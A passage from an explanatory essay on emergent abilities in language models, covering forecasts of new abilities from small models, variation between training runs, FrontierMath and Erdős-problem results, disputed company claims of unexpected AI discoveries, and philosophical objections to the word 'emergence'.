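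They tested the formula on OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved at stages during training. They fitted it only to the 3-billion-parameter models, which scored at or near chance on all four tests, and compared the forecast with the larger models' scores.

| Test | What it asks for | Furthest successful forecast, in training computation |
|---|---|---|
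| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times ahead |

With all the 3-billion-parameter models included, every forecast of the loss at which an ability would appear came within 0.1 of the true value. That error is small, since a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15 per cent at a loss of 1.9 and about 16.5 per cent at 1.8.

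This partly answers Wei's challenge, since weak models did contain usable information about when stronger ones would succeed. But the researchers already knew that the larger models had passed all four tests, and they compared different formulas on the same tests, so they were reconstructing known results. The method also broke down when they withheld more of the stronger 3-billion-parameter models. On MMLU it needed models trained with about 10²² operations, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues note that forecasting four times ahead in training compute is far short of the thousandfold range that OpenAI achieved on tests where models had already begun to improve.

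Snell's team made one forecast without knowing the answer, because they had no model large enough to test it. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 per cent of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The team predicted that a LLaMA 2 trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

Researchers also do not know why fine-tuning changes the point at which an ability first appears. It might speed up a change inside the network, or it might bring out an ability that the smaller model already had. In the second case, it would be misleading to say that the smaller model lacked the ability, because the prompt had only failed to elicit it.

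Researchers may also be able to predict a new ability by looking inside the network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually learned useful internal features while still doing badly at small algorithmic problems, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. A researcher who tracked those features might have predicted the change, but would have needed to know which ones to look for.

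### Luck between training runs

Forecasts of this kind assume that each size of model has one starting point. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small networks hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one task, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

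At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the largest loss on any single token, which varies continuously, so the metric did not cause the split.

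Suppose the chance that a training run produces a given ability is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 20 per cent chance of first seeing the ability at the smallest size, 32 per cent at the second, 29 per cent at the third and 15 per cent at the largest, and a 4 per cent chance of never seeing it. The graph will probably show a jump, but its position depends on chance. In this case, someone could forecast the probability of success, which changes smoothly with size.

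Some training runs may succeed with networks much smaller than those needed for most runs to succeed. In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A developer who trained one small model and saw it fail could easily have concluded that networks of that size could not do the task.

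Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao's team imitated separate runs. They took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer at random in 80 copies, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. In the version with half a billion parameters:

- with 5 per cent MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero, because they did not answer in the required format;
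- with 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing;
- with more than 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around 25 per cent or above.

Every copy of the version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with only 10 per cent. These results are weaker evidence about abilities than those from the addition task, because the models split mainly by whether they had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. It is also unclear how closely resetting two layers resembles training a large model from scratch. But ordinary training loss across the same kind of runs formed a single smooth cluster, which suggests that developers can trust the loss of a single run much more than its score on a particular task.

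### A steady index and a test that filled up

The largest public record of scores over time comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines results on many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer), the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15.

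Epoch AI fitted its line to the record-holding models up to June 2026 and extended it with a 90 per cent prediction interval. The line predicts 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch's September 2026 page on the model lists it at 167. This is a good forecast of a frontier model's general level, although only a few months ahead.

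Extrapolation has been less reliable over longer periods. Before reasoning models, the index rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144, but the best model at that time scored 162.5. Progress was smooth in both periods, but nobody could have inferred from the first that the second would be more than twice as steep.

The index also can't be used to predict results on a single test. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. The first and last scores here come from the Chinese outlet QbitAI's September 2026 report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and the two between come from Epoch's newsletters *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

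| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98 per cent and says that the model "saturates" the test. The first three scores are not strictly comparable with the last, because Epoch replaced the problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. That update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. An error in the answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked as a failure.

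OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch was using in March, along with their solutions. If that access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the 20. This suggests that access did not inflate the March score, but it doesn't test the September score.

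Someone could have predicted much of the rise with simple arithmetic. Percentages cannot go above 100, so it is better to follow the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. These went from about 0.05 in July to 0.15 in October and 0.61 in March, rising roughly 35 per cent a month. At that rate, the score would reach about 79 per cent in September and 92 per cent by the end of the year. Hindsight makes this method look better than it was, because the July score rests on two or three solved problems and the test later changed.

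People betting on the result were more cautious. On Manifold, a forecasting site where users bet with play money, the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied in May 2026 a 57 per cent chance that the best score by the end of the year would be between 60 and 80, and a 4 per cent chance that it would be 90 or more. By September the model had scored at least 90.

### How well people have forecast

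The AI Digest tested forecasting more widely at the end of 2024, when it asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI published the scores in a post written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were not typical of the public, since most had some experience in AI, usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

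| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

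The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks in the table, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent during the survey, so many people could start from the higher figure. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate. Based on the reasons a few dozen people gave, Epoch suggests that many did not extend the existing trend and that others expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

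The same forecasters did worse on revenue, which is not an emergent ability. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach 16 billion dollars, but it reached 30.4 billion. Their median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risks from medium to high, which it did.

Forecasters with stronger credentials have also tended to guess too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) cites the institute's finding from the previous year that subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had both underestimated progress on three tests, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The institute's current panel has forecast the best score on the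 hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median forecasts for 2030 are low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expect at least 60 per cent. The institute already thinks recent results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

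## Company claims of unexpected abilities, and what checks found

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, but AI companies have sometimes announced abilities that their models lacked or had acquired in a more ordinary way than the announcement implied. The reliability of a claim that an ability was unintended depends partly on how well the developers know their training data.

### The Bengali claim

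Quartz reported that the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast interviews with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Google vice-president, James Manyika, on 16 April 2023. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers that the most mysterious issue in AI was "emergent properties", in which systems teach themselves skills that nobody expected. CBS showed someone typing questions in Bengali and a Google program answering in Bengali and English. Pelley said that the program had "adapted on its own" to a language "which it was not trained to know". Manyika added that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google was trying to reach a thousand languages.

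Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own researchers had contradicted the claim that the program was not trained on Bengali. The program was PaLM, the model family that Wei and colleagues had tested, and the paper introducing it lists Bengali in the training data. According to BuzzFeed News, the paper puts Bengali's share at 0.026 per cent. The Daily Beast's *60 Minutes Made a Shockingly Wrong Claim About Google’s AI Chatbot Bard* gives the amount as roughly 194 million tokens. Together, these figures imply a total of about 750 billion tokens.

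Only about one token in 3,800 of PaLM's training data was Bengali, but the data still included a lot of Bengali text. Language models usually split Bengali words into more tokens than English ones. If each Bengali word took four tokens, PaLM was trained on about 48 million Bengali words, or nearly 500 novels of 100,000 words each.

Bengali's small share of the training data may also explain how Google's staff could have been sincerely surprised. As with three-digit addition, a large improvement in Bengali would barely have changed the training loss, so they would have had to test Bengali separately to notice it.

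Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to both Manyika's claim and Pelley's. She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it, and told BuzzFeed News that the claim was "unscoped" and "unsubstantiated". AIwire (2023) reported that she found the programme "painful to watch". Melanie Mitchell, who later co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hoped a journalist would use the segment as a case study in "how *not* to cover AI". A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the Bengali clip showed PaLM, not Bard, the Google chatbot that also appeared in the programme.

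Google answered that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, and that PaLM had learned those skills "on its own". Pichai had made this narrower claim at Google's 2022 developer conference, where he said that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". A year later, television viewers heard the broader claim that it had learned a language without any training on it.

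The narrower claim is more interesting, but CBS's segment did not establish it either. A collection of 750 billion tokens could easily include phrasebooks, bilingual websites and news stories published in both languages. Even if Google did not set out to teach PaLM translation, the model could have learned it from such text. A demonstration with a few questions also can't show how well a program translates. For that, Bengali speakers would have to mark its translations of many sentences that Google had not chosen.

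The Daily Beast went too far in the other direction when it concluded that PaLM had not taught itself a new skill because "It already knew the language." Knowing two languages is different from being able to translate between them, and Google's defence rested on that difference. The article also dismisses such programs as text predictors like the ones on a phone, but CBS's mistake about the training data is no evidence that PaLM could do only what a phone's keyboard does.

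### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

An Erdős problem is any of the many hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Some have occupied whole fields, and others have attracted almost no attention. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as solved or open.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. His website listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution, and he had missed these papers. Finding them was useful to mathematicians, because it's hard to search for a result that an author may have described in quite different words. But it was not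 new mathematics, as Weil's claim had implied.

OpenAI later began to publish proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE described one such set, ten results by GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. Lean would not have prevented the October 2025 mistake, because a correct copy of somebody else's proof also passes the check.

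### A fixed budget for open problems

Bloom then helped to design a better test, FrontierMath Erdős. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the most impressive mathematical results had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about how they got them. Outsiders could not tell how many problems a company had tried, how often it had failed or how much it had spent. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities".

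For the benchmark, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that standard.

Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, none dated later than 2022. A problem counted as solved only if the model wrote a proof or disproof in Lean that passed a checking program designed to withstand cheating. Google DeepMind's library of formal statements supplied 50 of the 68 conjectures, and an AI system translated the other 18 into Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom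 reviewed each translation.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which do not count towards its score. Over all attempts, including the official ones, it solved five problems:

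| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its official score did not depend on two lucky runs. Every success on the other three problems cost more than 300 dollars, so the official limit would have stopped those runs before they finished.

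The table also shows why reports should include failures. Someone who reported only the cheapest success on each problem could say that Astra had solved five significant open problems for less than $1,600. But Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts, including 172 attempts on the other problems, all of which failed.

The score probably understates how much mathematics Astra could do, because writing a proof in Lean takes a lot of extra work. Another OpenAI model had earlier resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists this result among AI's significant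 autonomous contributions to research mathematics.

Epoch's figure of two out of 68 was also soon out of date as a measure of what AI could do with these problems. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch's figure is still the better guide to how often one model succeeds at a known cost, since a list of solved problems leaves out failed attempts.

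### A hypothesis with a head start

Biologists can't settle a claim with a proof checker, so it is harder to establish what a model contributed. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating programs that propose research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had asked it how certain pieces of DNA turn up in quite different species of bacteria, which his team had worked out but not yet published. Within two days, the system's top suggestion matched the team's answer, that the DNA spreads by attaching itself to the tails of many different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

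Nobody had published that answer, so this was not a repeat of the Erdős mistake. But the system could work from a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team reported that these pieces of DNA use phage tails. It still had to suggest that they could do this with a wider range of phages. That inference was correct and useful, but it was a much smaller step than it would seem to someone who did not know about the earlier paper.

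### An enzyme system and a dissertation

A more serious dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, announcing that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the bacterial system behind widely used gene-editing tools, was also first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

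Anthropic instructed Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the 20 that looked most promising. One copy noticed evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an enzyme in a phage. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of short RNA molecules, and they named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

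The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company claimed that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and an extra protein beside them. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results did not demonstrate gene editing.

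Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the claim to have been first. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, he says that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and his group had identified the repeats and the protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. His group had not published its findings, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes, and he was concerned that Anthropic had used them to train later models. He was also struck that Claude had used data from the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed.

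Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other records from Mestre that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. These records support his account of what he shared, but they are not evidence that Anthropic used it, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established this.

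Mestre told CNN that he could not prove that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search with more prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, but did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed that Claude was given a broad instruction and had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called "a real shift" from asking a program to analyse a particular dataset.

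Claude seems to have found the repeats without being told to look for them, if Anthropic's account of Claude's instructions is complete. As far as anyone has shown, the finding had not been published before. It was probably not new to specialists, since Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many of them already knew about these systems.

Anthropic could do much to settle whether Mestre's material had an effect. It could search its training data for distinctive phrases from his drafts, such as "jumbotrons", his group's nickname for the enzymes. It could also publish the prompts and the full record of the 950 copies' work, or repeat the search with a model it finished training before Mestre shared his findings. If the older model found the same repeats, his drafts could not have been necessary. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because older models are generally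 weaker.

### Four checks

Four questions would have exposed most of the problems in these cases:

- *Was the skill in the training data?* Mitchell could answer this for PaLM because Google had published how much of each language it used. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Mestre's drafts. Epoch AI avoided the difficulty by choosing problems that had no known solution in August 2026, after the training data of every model it tested had ended.
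- *Was the answer already published?* An empty search result is weak evidence that it wasn't, since even Bloom had missed ten papers about problems on his own website. It helps to ask specialists, who may also know of unpublished work.
- *What help did people give?* People can contribute the question, the examples, the tools or the choice of which output to pursue. Penadés's question already contained a good deal of knowledge about what needed explaining. Bloom also chose the questions in Epoch's test, but neither he nor Epoch AI helped Astra while it worked.
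- *Who graded it, and did they count the failures?* Anthropic's scientists judged their own system's discovery. Their company's claim about protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, had better support. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude's designs worked against 14 of 15 targets and that two outside laboratories did the testing, although the company reported the results itself.

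A claim that fails one check can still have value, but it usually needs to be narrowed. For example, PaLM may have learned to translate with little or no deliberate teaching, GPT-5 found papers an expert had missed, and Claude picked out a pattern that several biologists consider worth studying.

### What a failed claim shows about emergence

A failed claim of this kind removes one piece of evidence for step 4 of the emergence reply, that large models have abilities smaller ones lack. Steps 2 and 3 do not rely on such claims.

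Even step 4 may be true in a particular case. Wei and colleagues' definition does not depend on where an ability comes from, so PaLM's Bengali translation could be emergent in their sense even though the training data included Bengali. To find out, someone would have to give the same translation test to PaLM models of several sizes, but *60 Minutes* showed only one model. The segment also could not show whether PaLM had formed a simpler internal description of the two languages, which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would look for.

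A confirmed claim doesn't establish emergence by itself either. Astra solved two of Epoch's problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, but the models may differ in training and design as well as size. The score is also all-or-nothing, like exact-match accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Sol got close. The budget also affects which abilities seem absent. Astra could not solve problem 571 with a limit of $300 but could with $617.

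Epoch's result bears on Doctorow's claim that language models cannot contain our future surprises. In August 2026 nobody knew a proof or disproof of either problem, and by September Astra had produced one for each. Like AlphaEvolve, Astra had an automatic checker. It could test its drafts in Lean as it worked and correct the steps that failed. Doctorow could still say that a model without a checker would have been stuck. Epoch AI did not test this, but the unit distance proof is some evidence against it, because OpenAI's model wrote those 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and the 1.2 million lines of Lean came afterwards.

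## The objection that "emergence" explains nothing

An ability can be real, unplanned and honestly reported, and still be unexplained. Someone who says that a model's skill at translation "emerged" has reported that it appeared, but hasn't explained how. Many critics think people never explain anything by using the word, and not all of these critics think AI is "just statistics". For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the best-known version of the objection, has long warned that AI could be extremely dangerous.

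### Yudkowsky's test

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky compares emergence with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, and with vitalism, the theory that living bodies run on a special force. Both seemed to explain something, but neither told anyone what to expect. He thinks the same is true of calling intelligence emergent, because believing it allows no new predictions about any mind. He adds that the word, taken literally, applies to everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent explains it no better than saying it is not a quark.

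Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. For example, chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics, a theory that anyone can check. "Arises from" would mean the same thing there. But nobody would accept "arisence" as an explanation of gravity, and he thinks nobody should accept "emergence" as an explanation either.

The objection suggests testing any sentence that contains "emergent" by deleting the word, or replacing it with "arising" or "magical", and asking whether the new sentence leads you to expect anything different. For example, "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which seems to predict as much.

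Herd immunity, an example from *What is emergence, after all?*, allows a better claim. If one person with a disease infects *R* others when nobody is immune, then each case infects (1 − *p*)*R* others when a share *p* of the population is immune and people mix at random. Outbreaks die out when this number is below 1, so *p* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*. For measles, *R* is about 15, so the threshold is about 93 per cent. The claim that herd immunity emerges at 93 per cent can be tested, and it is only roughly right because people don't mix at random. It would be just as informative with "arises" in place of "emerges", since the prediction comes from the model of infection.

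### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in nature

In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, an October 2025 article for the Institute of Art and Ideas, the philosopher John Heil also objects that rival accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different things. Philosophers disagree about causation too, but they can point to examples of it that everyone accepts. Many scientists call something emergent when people cannot predict or explain it from what they know about the thing it emerges from. According to the article's introduction, this mistakes "gaps in explanation for gaps in reality".

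By that definition, superconductivity stopped being emergent when physicists explained it in 1957, even though the metals themselves had not changed. Bedau's definition of weak emergence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what people know.

Heil also remarks that genuinely emergent things would seem to be accidental additions to the cosmos, but this counts against strong emergence, which the emergence reply does not use. His complaint about ignorance applies to the reply's defenders, at least when they treat "nobody can explain this yet" as a discovery about the model. In a comment below the article, a reader named Bry Willis usefully distinguished two uses of the word. It is harmless when it points to a mechanism, as when chemists say that water's properties emerge from the way hydrogen and oxygen combine, but it becomes bad science when it replaces one.

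### Six meanings in language-model research

Papers on language models have made "emergence" even harder to define. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023), which checks popular claims about these models, identifies at least four uses of "emergent properties" and divides one of them into two readings.

| A property is "emergent" if ... | Rogers and Luccioni's objection |
|---|---|
| the model has it without explicit training for it | This can mean either of the next two things |
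| the training data did not cover it | Nobody has demonstrated a case |
| the training data covered it, but the developers did not know | Training becomes an expensive way to find out what is on the web |
| the model learned it from its training data | "Learned" would do |
| larger models have it and smaller ones lack it | Smaller models can sometimes acquire it with help, and larger ones may only have absorbed more material that resembles the test |
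| it appears sharply and unpredictably with scale | The metric may create the jump, and researchers have tested too few sizes to see the curve |

An ability can meet some of these definitions but not others. PaLM's Bengali translation, for example, might be emergent in the sense that nobody explicitly taught it, but not in the sense that the training data didn't cover it.

Rogers and Luccioni also question Wei's contrast between GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI could forecast from far smaller models, and the abilities that nobody could forecast. OpenAI chose in advance what to forecast and designed its training to make scaling predictable. Wei and colleagues took their examples from tests that nobody had planned for in this way. Some of the difference in predictability may therefore come from the effort developers put into prediction.

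Rogers and Luccioni's strongest claim is that there is no evidence that models have abilities they did not learn from data. To show that a model has such an ability, researchers would have to rule out any basis for its answers in the training text, and nobody has a method for doing this. Writing new questions isn't enough, because the training text may already contain close matches. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30 per cent of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data, and those datasets are far smaller than a language model's.

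Rogers and Luccioni's standard combines two questions that are better kept apart, whether a model's answers go beyond its training data and whether its skills do. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems show that an answer can go beyond the data. The skill of writing proofs was certainly in the data, in thousands of textbooks and papers. Their claim still holds for skills, but it is a modest one, since people also learn to write proofs by reading other people's.

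Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent in the broader sense that philosophers apply to a tornado, which consists of air and debris but behaves quite unlike either. At present nobody can use a language model's weights to explain what it has learned. But they point out that the same is true of a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Step 2 of the emergence reply is therefore easy to defend, but it doesn't distinguish large models from simple ones. Showing that large models are special requires the evidence for step 4.

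Rogers and Luccioni ask researchers to state what they mean by such terms, and some now do. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) cites their work, calls its own definition one of several, and bases it on typical features of scaling curves, including nonlinear improvement on a task. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) argues that emergence which depends on the choice of measure "is not a reliable scientific concept". It instead defines emergence as global order that arises from local interactions, and requires a system that applies a single local rule repeatedly until it settles. Both definitions are clear, but a system could meet either one without meeting the other, so readers still have to check which one a paper uses.

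### Mystery as a selling point

Critics also object that the word "emergence" makes products and theories seem mysterious and therefore impressive. This is separate from the earlier complaints about missing mechanisms. A scientist can say plainly that nobody knows how a model does something, without creating any mystique. And a company can describe a product as almost magical even when its engineers understand how it works.

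The worry about mystique goes back at least to Hillis (1988), a designer of parallel computers, who wrote that the idea of emergent intelligence was popular partly because it seemed inscrutable. People could believe that physics governs the brain and still deny that anyone could explain thought mechanically. For those who feared such an explanation, emergence was "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

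In his light-hearted dialogue *Emergence: Profoundly trivial* (2022), the network scientist Petter Holme calls emergence trivial because everybody is used to moving between levels, as when biologists discuss cells and doctors discuss tissues. He also calls it profound because the mathematics can be formidable. Lars Onsager needed a filing cabinet of notes to solve the two-dimensional Ising model, and nobody has solved the three-dimensional one. Holme concludes that emergence is a helpful concept "but nothing to mystify", and admits that complex-systems researchers have sometimes promoted themselves with spiritual overtones.

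*What is emergence, after all?* agrees, and illustrates the problem with a Persian story about an art teacher who could not draw horses' hooves. When his students insisted on a horse, he drew tall grass over its feet and told them that horses belong in fields. Many scientific papers, it says, are precise until they reach something that is hard to model, and then use "emergence" to cover the gap, as the teacher used the grass.

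Calling an AI ability "emergent" can hide something the public needs to know. Rogers and Luccioni argue that belief in emergent properties encourages the idea that engineers cannot, or need not, specify where a model is safe to use. A company that calls an ability a surprise also makes the model sound more powerful while giving outsiders nothing to check. Developers sometimes don't know how their models do things, and then they should say so. But the objection is fair when they could easily have found out, for instance by searching the training data.

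### What the word can rule out

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied by comparing "emergent" with "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller parts of a problem. Knowing that quicksort, a standard way of sorting lists, is recursive isn't enough to write the program, but it tells a programmer where to look. The reader argued that calling consciousness emergent similarly directs researchers to the interactions between neurons, and predicts that no single neuron is conscious. Another reader objected that by this definition, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a brain, since no neuron weighs that much. Hardly anyone who calls consciousness emergent uses the word in such an ordinary sense.

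One reader gave a better answer, using the example of a traffic jam. Some jams have a simple cause, such as a ten-car pile-up that has closed five of six lanes. Others form only because many drivers each react to the car in front. Calling the second kind "emergent" rules out a central cause like the pile-up, so we shouldn't expect to find a wreck to clear. Other readers pointed out that the word also rules out a queen directing the bees in her colony, as people once believed, and a planner setting market prices.

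Yudkowsky asked these readers whether it wasn't suspicious that so many of them found the concept useful but defined it differently. Some replied that people also disagree about the definitions of "cause" and "intelligence". That is true, but anyone who uses the word should still define it. If "emergent" means "without central control", then calling a language model's skill at French emergent means that no programmer wrote it and no single component contains it. This is informative, but it would be equally true of the model's bad habits, and it doesn't help predict what the next model will be able to do.

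### Carroll and Parola's types

Carroll and Parola offer the most careful reply, because their definition allows a claim of emergence to be false. It requires that simplifying before predicting give the same result as simplifying afterwards, and most simplifications fail this test. For example, when a number doubles at every step, its last digit always determines the next last digit, so a number ending in 7 becomes one ending in 4. The first digit isn't enough to predict the next first digit, because 14 and 15 both begin with 1 but double to 28 and 30. By this standard, only the last-digit description emerges.

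They distinguish these types:

- *Type 0, featureless*: the simplifying map passes the test, and nobody assumes that the detailed system has separate parts. For example, the ordinary mechanics of large objects emerges from quantum mechanics under the right conditions.
- *Type 1, local*: both descriptions have parts, and each higher-level part consists of a particular nearby group of lower-level parts. In Type 1a, a short formula gives the map, as when the speeds of molecules give a gas its pressure. In Type 1b, the map can't be made much shorter than a list of cases. Their example is the glider in the Game of Life.
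- *Type 2, nonlocal*: the lower level still determines everything, but higher-level things or their interactions are spread across many distant parts. A treaty affects relations between countries, though nobody can identify it with any particular group of atoms.
- *Type 3, augmented*: the higher-level description includes extra variables that the lower level does not determine.

Types 0, 1 and 2 are varieties of weak emergence, while Type 3 is close to strong emergence. Carroll and Parola write an equation for Type 3 in which the next state of a particle such as an electron would depend on its own state, the particles around it, and an additional term for the new variables. A "filter" would multiply this term by zero in small experiments and by a nonzero number in systems such as a living brain. They see no reason in current physics to believe this, but the equation at least shows what a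 strong emergentist would have to defend.

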